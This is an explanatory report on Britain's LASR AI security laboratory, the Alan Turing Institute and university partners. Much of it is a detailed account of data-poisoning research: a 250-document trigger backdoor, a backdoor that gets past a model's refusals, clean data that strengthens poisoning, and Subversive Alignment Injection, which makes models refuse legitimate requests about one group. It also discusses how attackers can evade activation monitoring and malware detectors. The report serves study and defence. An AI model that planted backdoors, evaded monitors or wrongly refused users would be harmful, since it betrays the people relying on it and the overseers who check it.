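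A family tree of models based only on their weights would miss connections created by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. The new model may inherit the old one's habits and faults without having similar weights.

Another topic was how to monitor models in use. The Turing said that earlier work had looked for attacks by recording a model's inputs and outputs. It now wanted to know what defenders should record when they have full access to the model's internals. The obvious candidates are activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates between input and output. An email containing a prompt injection might look harmless as text but produce activations similar to those of earlier attacks.

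What to record is partly a question of storage. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes a number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for an email of roughly 750 words. An office could not keep all of this data for every message, so defenders have to work out which small part reveals an attack. An attacker who learns which part they watch can try to keep it looking normal.

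The Turing was more cautious about AI as a weapon. It wanted to prepare for autonomous AI attackers through exercises and lessons from past incidents, but said technical research on them would not be its main focus in the first year, because much of it was speculative and could be sensitive. By 2026 it was advertising for the head of an Offensive Security Unit, so this caution seems to have been temporary.

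### Testing advanced models

The largest theme was closest to AISI's work, and Plexal left it out of its notice to companies. Under this theme, the Turing asked what guarantee testers have that their results still apply after a model changes. For example, testers might spend weeks measuring how well a new model can break into computers and conclude that its safeguards are adequate. Its maker might then release a quantised version, which a user fine-tunes on hacking manuals.

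The factory component at (1, 2) gives a reason for doubt, since it went from pass to fail when only the precision of two weights changed. Fine-tuning is a bigger worry because its purpose is to change what a model does. Testers could repeat every test for each new version, but the tests can be expensive and a popular open model may have thousands of variants. A proof that some results carry over would save a lot of work, so this is one of the better questions for a theorist.

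The Turing also wanted help setting risk thresholds. Testers would treat one level of ability as a "red line" that signals a significantly higher risk, and put a "yellow line" far enough below it to allow for test errors and the time needed to prepare defences. A separate topic was whether any narrow AI tool, as opposed to a general chatbot, could cause more than $100 billion of harm a year.

The Turing asked whether future models would be easier to attack, and cited mixed evidence. Google's researchers had found that more capable Gemini models resisted some automated attacks better but were more vulnerable to attacks based on meaning. Another group had found that larger models were more vulnerable to "many-shot" attacks, which fill the prompt with many invented conversations in which an assistant obeys harmful requests. The Turing also asked how much planted data an attacker would need to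 poison a future model, which its own team studied in 2025 with AISI and Anthropic.

### Which projects won

The Turing's and LASR's pages about the laboratory do not name the winning projects or link any paper to one of the five themes. The call's research questions are therefore much better documented in public than the work the Turing funded.

The Alan Turing Institute's 2024-25 accounts give a total for each university that received a large grant, covering all of the institute's work. Lancaster, which McFadden named as a recipient of LASR money, received £456,479, up from £272,751 the year before. Projects under the call were capped at £200,000, so the total must cover several awards, none of which the accounts link to the call. Queen's University Belfast, which he also named, is not listed individually. The call's projects may not be in these figures at all, because the Turing offered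 service contracts subject to VAT and might not count them as grants.

The accounts also list a payment of £477,337 to the NCSC, which had received nothing the year before. The NCSC could not have applied under the call because it is a government body, and the accounts give no reason for the payment.

If LASR funded one project at each of McFadden's eight universities, and each project was within the call's funding limits, the total would have been between £400,000 and £1.6 million. That is at most about a fifth of LASR's first £8.22 million.

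Funding from the Turing's defence programme does not prove that a project won the AI security call, because the programme ran other competitions. The institute's *Call for proposals* on machine learning vulnerabilities sought experts to write a report on weaknesses in models for defence. Its *Call for proposals* (2024) on space, which closed six weeks after the AI security call, covered the cyber security of AI in satellites. The UK government also announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, run by AISI, with the same ceiling of £200,000 a project. An AI security paper that thanks a government funder could come from any of these.

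Lancaster's work shows how easy it is to confuse the sources of funding. Its researchers reviewed more than 9,100 publications to find gaps in AI security research. The subject would have suited the call well, but DSIT commissioned the review, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research*.

The best evidence would be a paper whose authors thank the Turing's defence programme for supporting work on one of the 39 topics between October 2024 and March 2025. Some projects may never produce such a paper, because the Turing required a final technical report rather than a journal article, and researchers needed its approval before publishing. It also asked researchers to report dead ends, which are the results least likely to reach a journal.

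## The Alan Turing Institute's own team and the data poisoning experiment

The Turing commissions research from universities and also employs its own AI security researchers. Several of them worked with AISI and Anthropic on a 2025 study of data poisoning, probably the most widely reported research to involve LASR's partners. In May 2025, McFadden said that LASR was paying for a team of nine at the institute. Neither LASR nor the Turing appears to have named them, so outsiders have to guess who they are from papers and staff profiles.

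### The researchers and their papers

Six Turing researchers are among the poisoning study's 13 authors: Ed Chapman, Burak Hasircioglu, Ezzeldin Shereen, Carlos Mougan, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks. Mavroudis and Hicks lead the institute's AI for Cyber Defence research centre. Hicks says in the institute's *Theme Lead, AI for Cyber Defence, Alan Turing Institute* that the centre builds autonomous agents to protect computer systems. The centre mainly uses large language models and deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

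Mavroudis also studies how AI can be used in cyber attacks. According to his profile at GovAI, a research organisation he is affiliated with, he led the section on cyber attacks in two editions of the International AI Safety Report. In his own profile, he lists the AI Cyber Risk Benchmark, which tests how well AI can exploit software flaws automatically. This expertise may be one reason LASR's Offensive Security Unit is at the Turing.

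Kureha Yamaguchi works in the institute's defence programme, where she looks for vulnerabilities in AI systems. One of her papers is *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their internal representations are the activations that a defender might want to monitor. An attacker who can access these activations usually has a copy of the model, which anyone can get if the developer publishes the weights.

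*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), which seems to come from the same group, is about AI systems that look up documents before answering a question. The attacker poisons the document collection with a single image, without tampering with the model's training. A company could therefore get bad answers even from a clean model.

None of these papers is firmly tied to LASR. Yamaguchi gives the Turing's defence programme as her affiliation, and LASR's research page lists no publications. The poisoning study's subject and acknowledgements link it slightly more closely to LASR.

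### What the experiment tested

To poison a language model, an attacker can publish pages on the web and wait for AI companies to collect them for training. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data. Larger models learn from more text, so on this assumption they should be harder to poison.

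Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

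The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. In an example published by Anthropic, a sentence about how plant cells absorb phosphate breaks off into fragments of several languages. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

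A backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense on command would be of little use to an attacker, but its effect is easy to measure right after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because the developer has not yet trained the model to refuse them.

The researchers measured the nonsense by its perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is to a model. For *n* tokens, perplexity is the *n*th root of the inverse of the product of the probabilities that the model gave them. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/4 and 1/9, the product is 1/36 and the perplexity is √36, or 6. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens.

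Each model continued 300 pieces of text, once with the trigger added and once without. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every size of model, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100, it failed on all of them. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, so "near-constant" is a fair description. The match was closer with 500 documents than with 250, where Anthropic's chart shows the smallest model learning the backdoor later and more weakly than the others.

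### Why a percentage was the wrong measure

Souly and colleagues put the average poisoned document at 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. (The average is longer than the recipe suggests, perhaps because gibberish splits into more tokens under a different model's vocabulary.) Dividing 420,000 by the size of each training set gives the attacker's share. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length the attacker would need to reach the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues used.

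| Weights in the model | Training text | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.00105% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The smallest and largest models could both be poisoned with 250 documents, which made up about one token in 29,000 of the smallest model's training data and one in 620,000 of the largest's. If the number of documents required had grown in proportion to the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400.

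One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, SUDO in angle brackets, so training on another billion ordinary pages does little to change what the model has learned to write after it. Larger models also learn more from each example. Bowen et al., in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had already tested 24 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

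Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks become easier as models grow. Larger models need more training text, so developers collect it from more of the web. This gives an attacker more places to plant documents, while the number required hardly changes. The inference is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it, because they put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves.

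### Other backdoors and other stages of training

The researchers repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training and continued training it on varying mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model then adjusted its weights fewer times in response to them.

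They also tried a more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with the trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For this experiment they fitted a formula to the success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = 0.86^*β*

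Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. As *β* grows, *k* shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 86%, whatever *n* is. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Many other formulas would fit the same data, as the researchers acknowledge, so this one summarises their results and shouldn't be used to predict what happens in much larger datasets.

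The number also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at the lowest. (The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step.) So 250 is a result for one backdoor and one way of training, and a developer could not safely use it as a reason to ignore 200 suspicious documents.

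### Who did what, and whether LASR paid

Anthropic's Javier Rando designed and ran the main experiment on models trained from scratch, with advice from two colleagues there. Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the work on Pythia and on fine-tuning. The Turing's most important contribution came earlier, when Ed Chapman and AISI's Xander Davies ran the experiments that suggested the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their percentage of the training data. Hasircioglu, Shereen, Mougan and Mavroudis helped design the study and analyse its results, and ran some of the additional experiments. Hicks was one of four senior advisers.

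Oxford, another LASR partner, was also involved. Davies and Gal (2025), who belong to both AISI and the Oxford machine learning group OATML, announced the result on OATML's website. Ten of the 13 authors therefore came from LASR's partners, and the other three were from Anthropic.

Even so, LASR does not appear in the paper's affiliations or acknowledgements, and Anthropic and AISI did not credit it when they publicised the study. The researchers thank two publicly funded computing centres, Baskerville in Birmingham and Isambard-AI in Bristol, and acknowledge "support from His Majesty's Government".

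That phrase could well refer to LASR. AISI's researchers already work for the government and would have little reason to thank it for support, so the money probably went to the Turing. The Turing's team was also receiving LASR funding by May 2025, five months before the paper came out, and in its 2024 call the Turing had asked how much planted data would poison a future model. But the institute's AI security programme with government agencies was older than LASR, and the phrase could equally refer to that. LASR probably paid for some of the Turing researchers' time, but nothing suggests that it paid for the main experiment, which Anthropic's staff ran.

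### How far the result reaches

The researchers acknowledge that they did not show that anyone could poison a commercial chatbot this way. A developer's later safety training might remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage by training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero.

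This test favoured the defender because the training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted. Real developers do not know which behaviour to target. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had also found that backdoors can survive safety training, particularly in larger models, though they had inserted theirs after the initial training. It is still unknown whether a backdoor planted through web pages would last in a very large model.

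The largest model that the team trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The same number of poisoned documents worked even as the training data grew more than twentyfold, but the experiment cannot show whether that number might also work for models a hundred times larger. Anthropic also cautions that more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code when given a signal, may be harder to plant than producing gibberish.

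Mavroudis and Hicks differed somewhat in emphasis from Anthropic on how easily an attacker could get documents into a training set. They wrote, in a passage quoted by The Independent, that an attacker could produce 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles without much trouble. Anthropic thought the finding was less useful to attackers, because their main difficulty had always been getting their material included at all. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would use one page could just make that page longer.

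Writing 250 articles is easy, but Wikipedia's editors would delete most pages of random characters, and a developer's filters should remove many of the rest. If only one page in twenty survived, the attacker would have to write 5,000 pages, still far fewer than the 155,000 that the old assumption implied for the largest model. Poisoned text that reads normally, like the German translations used with Pythia, would be harder to filter out than gibberish.

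Publishing the result carried some risk of encouraging attackers. Anthropic argued that openness favours defenders on balance, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The AI Security Institute gave a similar reason in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, saying it wanted to spur others to protect their models. Anthropic's argument assumes that inspection works, but finding an unknown backdoor in a finished model remains difficult.

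### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, published in November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data to a poisoned dataset even creates a backdoor that was not there before. None of the paper's authors lists a LASR partner as an affiliation.

In one experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request came from a user called Michael, and the replies contained nothing but numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists from the same model without the instruction, written for users with other names or none. The new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. (That a model can pass on a trait through unrelated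 numbers is odd in itself. Earlier researchers had called it subliminal learning.)

More training did not explain the difference. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern where nothing subliminal was going on:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Effect before | Effect after |
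|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names make a model answer like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Handwritten digits with a white patch, wrongly labelled as 7, teach a classifier to see other patched digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

A harmful trait was harder to bring out. The researchers trained models on examples of cheating at a task, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When these examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time when given that instruction. When trained on the cheating examples alone, it did so 6.7% of the time, about as often as the model without this training.

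Clarke and colleagues argue that clean data teaches the model which feature of the poisoned examples to connect with German. Let *t* be how strongly the model connects German with lists of numbers, and *m* how strongly it connects German with Michael. Every poisoned example contains both a list and Michael, so training on these examples only establishes that *t* + *m* = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this, and they argue that ordinary training tends to produce a large *t* and a small *m*. When a later question mentions Michael but is about something else, the response depends only on *m*, so the model replies in English. The clean lists have no Michael and no German, which forces *t* to 0 and therefore *m* to 1.

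Souly and colleagues did not see clean data strengthen their attacks, but their training data contrasted text with and without the trigger from the start. They trained their models on billions of tokens of text without the trigger. In the fine-tuning tests on Llama, they paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal.

The danger is greatest for a company that buys training data and checks it before use. The company could fine-tune a test model on the purchased set alone, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by combining the set with similar data of its own. Testing a model trained on the final mixture would be safer, though the tester would still need to guess the trigger.

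These attacks needed much more poisoned data than the 250 documents. The German lists made up nearly 5% of the combined dataset and the bird names about 3%, so the risk is greater for fine-tuning and AI supply chains than for text collected from the web. Clarke and colleagues used fairly small models and found that unrelated clean data weakened the effect.

### Ministers push the institute towards defence

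The Turing was in serious trouble while its researchers were finishing the poisoning study, and its problems went back some years. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported on an independent review that found clear value in the institute's work but called its governance a "hindrance". More than a dozen universities backed the institute, and a public research council funded it.

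In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute that defence and national security should be at the centre of its work and that its long-term funding might be reviewed. The institute agreed to do more on defence. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, it also told the government it would continue work on health and the environment that served the government's aims or the interests of the institute's other funders. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September.

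Staff also had objections. An anonymous whistleblower sent a complaint to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the institute's main funder. In answer to a parliamentary question, Vallance explained that UKRI had passed the complaint to the Turing to investigate, because the institute is independent and responsible for complaints from its own staff (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). This was procedurally correct, but it was probably little comfort to anyone complaining about the institute's leaders. The appeal to independence also seems at odds with a minister's letter telling the institute what to work on.

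AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, reported that the changes affected up to 140 staff and that the institute closed or transferred about a quarter of its projects. It also reported that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, closed a case on the Turing in March 2026 with formal advice on governance. The chair, Doug Gurr, resigned on 1 April.

UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published that month, praised the institute's science but judged its strategy and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and the return of outside scientific advice. UKRI promised to help the incoming chief executive draw up a plan by September, and independent assessors would then check it.

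Some critics wanted the government to close the institute, but by the end of November it looked safer. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right path.

The case for narrowing the mission is that Britain has many universities that can apply AI to medicine or the climate, but few places where academics can work closely with intelligence agencies. The case against is that a national institute for AI loses much of its purpose if it serves mainly one customer, and that the researchers whose projects closed may be hard to replace.

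The institute has not moved entirely to defence and national security. In October 2026 its *Vacancy Search Results* still listed the environment, sustainability and fundamental AI research as mission areas alongside defence and national security. Health was missing, despite the previous year's assurance. The institute was also hiring a chief technology officer, and its *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* listing offered up to £115,000 a year for a permanent post.

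### What the change means for LASR

LASR's work at the Turing should benefit from this change, because AI security is now close to the centre of the institute's mission. The money also comes from the Integrated Security Fund, so a cut by the research council would not have ended the work directly. But the researchers still depend on the Turing to manage them, provide computers and keep good staff, and a year of resignations and closed projects probably made recruiting harder. The head of the Offensive Security Unit gets a two-year contract, while the language modelling post is permanent.

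A stronger focus on defence could also make LASR's research harder for outsiders to follow. The poisoning study was useful to them because a government body, a company and an academic institute published it together, in enough detail for others to challenge it. Research on attack techniques for intelligence agencies is much less likely to be published that way. If more of the institute's staff move to defence work, it will also become harder to tell which of their papers LASR funded, unless they start naming LASR in their acknowledgements.

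## University research at Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and elsewhere

At least one piece of university research, a March 2026 white paper on AI supply chains, names LASR as its funder. Plexal wrote it with Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which studies how countries build up their cyber security. The ten doctoral students Oxford promised at the launch do not appear to have published a paper that credits the laboratory.

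### Oxford's ten doctoral students

The students are spread across Computer Science, Engineering Science, Physics, Statistics and the Mathematical Institute. The University of Oxford described their work as "fundamental and applied research into AI and Machine Learning security", which would cover almost any topic in the Turing's 2024 call. Neither the university nor LASR appears to have published the students' names or subjects. Some of the work may be theoretical, since statisticians and mathematicians are the most likely to study guarantees such as differential privacy, but this is a guess.

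David De Roure, a professor at the Oxford e-Research Centre, directs LASR's academic side. On 5 December 2024 he was looking forward to helping LASR "build a team" (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2024), so he had probably not finished recruiting. McFadden counted ten doctorates in May 2025. Oxford's academic year starts in October, so most of the students probably began in October 2025. Some computer science students publish within a year or so, but many mathematics students take longer. The lack of papers isn't a bad sign yet, though it means outsiders have no published work to judge.

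Oxford called the ten an "initial cohort", implying that more would follow. In March 2026 LASR listed no doctoral vacancies. By May its home page had unfinished entries for Oxford, Queen's and the Turing, which suggests a plan to advertise places at all three. There is no public sign of a second cohort at Oxford or of any elsewhere.

*MIP against Agent* (2025), an Oxford paper on images that can hijack an AI agent operating a computer, has links to two LASR partners, but these are not enough to credit LASR with the work. Yarin Gal, who contributed to it, holds a fellowship that the Turing administers, and Adel Bibi had a grant from AISI. However, the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence funded the fellowship, and the paper's long acknowledgements, which include Austrian research programmes and companies such as Google and Bosch, do not mention LASR.

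### The supply chain white paper

For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, then held a workshop in September 2025 with 17 people from ten organisations, and combined the results with a review of existing studies. They wanted a common vocabulary for the parts of an AI system and the places where each can go wrong.

They divide the supply chain into five layers. For the travel agency that downloads a free translation model, these would be:

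| Layer | What it covers | The travel agency's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers and the basic software built into them | Processors in a data centre it has never seen |
| Compute infrastructure | Cloud services and the tools that run them | A rented server |
| AI core | Data, algorithm and model | The translation model and whatever text trained it |
| Deployment | Software that puts the model into service and monitors it | The program that loads the model and answers requests |
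| Integration and user interfaces | Connections to other systems and to people | The "translate" button in its brochure editor |

The agency controls the last layer and perhaps part of the deployment layer. It depends on third parties it doesn't know for the rest, and they in turn depend on others.

Plexal and GCSCC also list eleven "grey zones" where nobody is clearly responsible for security. One is data labelling by outside contractors, whose mistakes are hard to trace once a model has learned from them. Another is staff using AI tools their employer has not approved. If an agency clerk pastes a customer's passport details into a public chatbot, the security team cannot protect the data because it does not know the clerk shared them.

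The two headline figures come from the survey, in which, according to Plexal and GCSCC, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain and 28% said their organisation had changed suppliers because of problems with trust or compliance. These percentages match 14 and 5 people out of 18. The 18 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true figure from about 55% to 91%. The organisations surveyed included the Turing, Cisco and GCSCC itself, all of which take part in LASR. Some organisations sent more than one person, so the percentages count people rather than organisations.

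"Limited or partial" is also an easy answer to qualify for, since hardly any company can see every component of the software it uses. It is more surprising that four of the 18 did not choose it. The supplier figure is more useful, because changing a supplier costs money and people are likely to remember doing it.

The white paper describes how a backdoor could reach a customer. An attacker could plant it in a training dataset, in a ready-made model on a public site, or in the material a company uses for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning comes last, so the model may already have passed its security checks. A company that tests a model only when it arrives would miss a backdoor added during fine-tuning.

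The proposed defences are sensible but mostly general: continuous monitoring, contracts that require security measures, cryptographic checks that a model is the one its maker released, and filters that block known triggers. The filters help only against backdoors that somebody has already found. The cryptographic checks would catch a tampered copy of a good model, but a model poisoned by its maker would pass.

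Two of the five incidents the white paper uses as warnings, malware at the chip manufacturer TSMC and the SolarWinds attack of 2020, were ordinary cyber attacks through a supplier. In the SolarWinds case, attackers hid malicious code in a software update that thousands of organisations installed. Plexal and GCSCC expect similar attacks on AI. They conclude that existing supply chain practices are a good foundation. This seems right, and it makes their advice easier to follow. The published text still contains a note to "cite WEF report", so it seems to have had only light editing.

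### Ingredient lists and shared suppliers

GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain*, a summary of its research, describes two further projects. One is about bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components. If somebody finds malicious code in a software component, a company with a bill of materials for its software can look up whether it is affected instead of searching every machine. The researchers interviewed representatives of the main initiatives trying to create bills of materials for AI.

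Their preliminary finding is that these lists are necessary but not sufficient. With ordinary software, a company can compare its list with public databases of known flaws. There is no global equivalent of these databases for AI, and it is hard to prove that each item on the list is intact. The travel agency's list might correctly name the translation model, its version and its uploader even if the model contained a backdoor.

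The other project models how harm spreads when many organisations depend on a few suppliers. Suppose 40 companies are split evenly among four AI providers, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each provider in a year. On average, two companies suffer an attack each year (4 × 0.05 × 10). If all 40 use the same provider, the average is still two (0.05 × 40), but the chance that all 40 suffer an attack in the same year rises from about one in 160,000, if the attacks are independent, to one in 20.

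A supplier compromise becomes a problem for the government, and not just for the banks involved, when it affects 40 banks rather than two. The example leaves out the main argument for large suppliers, that they can afford better security. If the single provider's annual risk were 1% instead of 5%, the average would fall to 0.4 companies a year, but all 40 would still be compromised together once a century on average. GCSCC is still developing its models and has not reported results from them.

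### Measuring whether a country is ready

Oxford's other promised subject was national preparedness, on which GCSCC has produced a checklist for governments. Work on the checklist began before LASR existed. Oxford Martin School's *GCSCC creates AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2023) announced British government funding for it in December 2023, almost a year before McFadden's speech. The centre now presents it as part of its work for LASR, so the laboratory probably took over an existing project, much as it did at the Turing.

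GCSCC tried a prototype of the checklist in Mongolia in February 2025 and in Cyprus the next month. Its *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness* describes the Cyprus trial, in which researchers held two days of focus groups at the offices of the Digital Security Authority. They asked about topics including national strategy, regulation, incident response, business practices and public trust. The centre also took the checklist to a workshop in Singapore as part of LASR, which the UK foreign ministry leads.

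The finished version, GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), has 59 indicators in ten areas. The centre consulted more than 200 experts over two years and tested the metric in three countries. The indicators cover threats to AI, threats from AI, and the use of AI for defence. One assesses whether the police and courts have the skills to deal with crimes that use AI, another whether organisations can buy insurance against losses from a compromised AI system, and a third whether a country's dependence on AI has created new kinds of critical infrastructure.

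Governments may find the indicators useful as an agenda for a meeting, but they are less obviously a metric, because the published document has no scale for scoring a country and no threshold for passing an indicator. Some indicators require only that officials have given "consideration" to a question, which a government could satisfy with a single memo. Others are much more demanding, such as the one on whether the general population follows safe practices. Two teams assessing the same country could easily disagree, and a total out of 59 would mean little.

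The new metric's looseness is useful because Mongolia and Britain have very different resources, and a fixed standard might be too harsh on Mongolia and too lenient on Britain. GCSCC has long used a maturity model to review countries' general cyber security, including that of Cyprus in 2017 and 2021, and could compare answers from repeated visits. The new metric will be more useful if it also allows comparisons over time.

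At GCSCC's conference in Oxford from 29 September to 1 October 2025, officials from Mongolia and Cyprus talked about the trials, and other delegates used the checklist to work through two imaginary crises. The research programme on the day before the main conference included jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and Subversive Alignment Injection, an attack that a researcher from Belfast had helped to develop.

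### What LASR added in Belfast

At Queen's University Belfast, the Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT) bases its LASR work on the Cyber-AI Hub, which the government was already funding. Innovate UK's *Northern Ireland cybersecurity centre gets UK government backing* (2023) put the investment at £18.9 million, including £11 million from the New Deal for Northern Ireland, a government funding package for the region.

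Later figures are lower. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026), which the consultancy Steer Economic Development carried out, gives £10.4 million from the New Deal and £4.5 million from the partners delivering the programme. Neither sum came from LASR. The evaluators recorded how the hub's four strands were doing in 2025:

| Strand | Target | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects with companies | 8 | Five active, with four of the original eight companies gone |
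| Doctoral students | 15 | 13 still enrolled, all due to finish by March 2027 |
| Bursaries for master's degrees | 40 | Slow recruitment, but near the target |
| Annual survey of Northern Ireland's cyber security industry | 3 | Two published and a third in draft |

Three of the four companies that left had already produced a prototype or a demonstration. Projects started seven or eight months late because of the rules on public subsidies to companies, and DSIT attributes the departures partly to those delays and partly to changes of staff and strategy. The security firm Arqit bought the team and technology of one company that left, Ampliphae, and doubled the team from five people to ten. Arqit said the skills gained at the hub were part of the reason it chose Belfast for a new office.

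LASR itself appears to have added much less. Plexal mentioned a "dedicated maker space", a workshop where companies and academics could build and test security tools that use AI. Neither Plexal nor LASR has published its cost, opening date or list of users. The 15 doctoral students should not count towards LASR's total either, because the hub recruited them in 2023/24, before the laboratory existed.

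CSIT's research also predates LASR, though LASR may have paid for more of it. At the launch, CSIT's deputy director, Paul Miller, described malware detectors that resist disguised malware and the formal verification of AI models in autonomous vehicles as "our current research". In June 2023, Martinez Del Rincon, Miller and colleagues (2023) had already listed malware analysis among the group's areas of expertise in *Security Intelligence*.

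### Training a detector on disguised malware

A traditional antivirus program compares files with a list of known threats, so it misses new ones. A detector that uses machine learning looks for features that are more common in malicious programs than in harmless ones. This lets it catch unfamiliar malware, but attackers can try to evade it by imitating harmless programs.

Suppose a detector for malicious phone apps adds 4 points if an app sends text messages and 2 if it reads the owner's contacts. It subtracts 1 point for each feature common in legitimate apps, such as a map, a settings page or a choice of languages, and blocks any app that scores 4 or more. A fraudulent app that reads contacts and sends texts to expensive numbers scores 6. If its developer adds all three of those features, the score falls to 3 and the detector lets the app through, although it is just as harmful as before.

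The detector wrongly treated harmless features as evidence that the rest of the app was harmless. That inference was correct for most of the apps it was trained on, because nobody had yet tried to deceive it. The developer can correct this by disguising some malicious apps, labelling them as malicious and training the detector again. Retraining reduces how much a map lowers an app's score, perhaps from 1 point to 0.25. The disguised fraudulent app would then score 5.25, so the detector would block it.

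The correction can also make the detector block an honest app. A messaging app reads contacts and sends texts too, and if it has four of the harmless features, its score rises from 2 to 5. A real detector has thousands of features and could find better ones, such as whether a message goes out only after the owner taps a button.

In *Robust Android Malware Detection System against Adversarial Attacks using Q-Learning* (2021), which is not from Belfast, researchers attacked their own detectors, found many altered malicious apps that the detectors classed as harmless, retrained the detectors and then repeated the attacks. The last step is the weak point in such a test, because a detector that withstands the attacks it trained on may still fail against a different one, and criminals will not limit themselves to the researchers' methods.

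Miller said this work was crucial for the internet of things (household and industrial devices with a network connection). Many of these devices have no screen to show a warning and rarely receive updates, so attackers who learn to fool a detector may be able to keep doing so for years. No malware result from Belfast appears to credit LASR, so there are no figures for how much the laboratory has improved such detectors.

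### A Belfast study of poisoned refusals

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes the attack on language models that featured at the Oxford research day. It is the closest thing to a Belfast result with numbers. Ihsen Alouani works at CSIT, and his co-authors are at the University of California, Riverside.

Subversive Alignment Injection is an attack on the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The attacker adds refusals of reasonable requests about a chosen group or topic to the training data, and the model learns to refuse those too. For example, a medical chatbot could politely decline to answer questions from patients of one ethnic group. A filter that looks for harmful output would miss this because the refusals contain nothing false or offensive.

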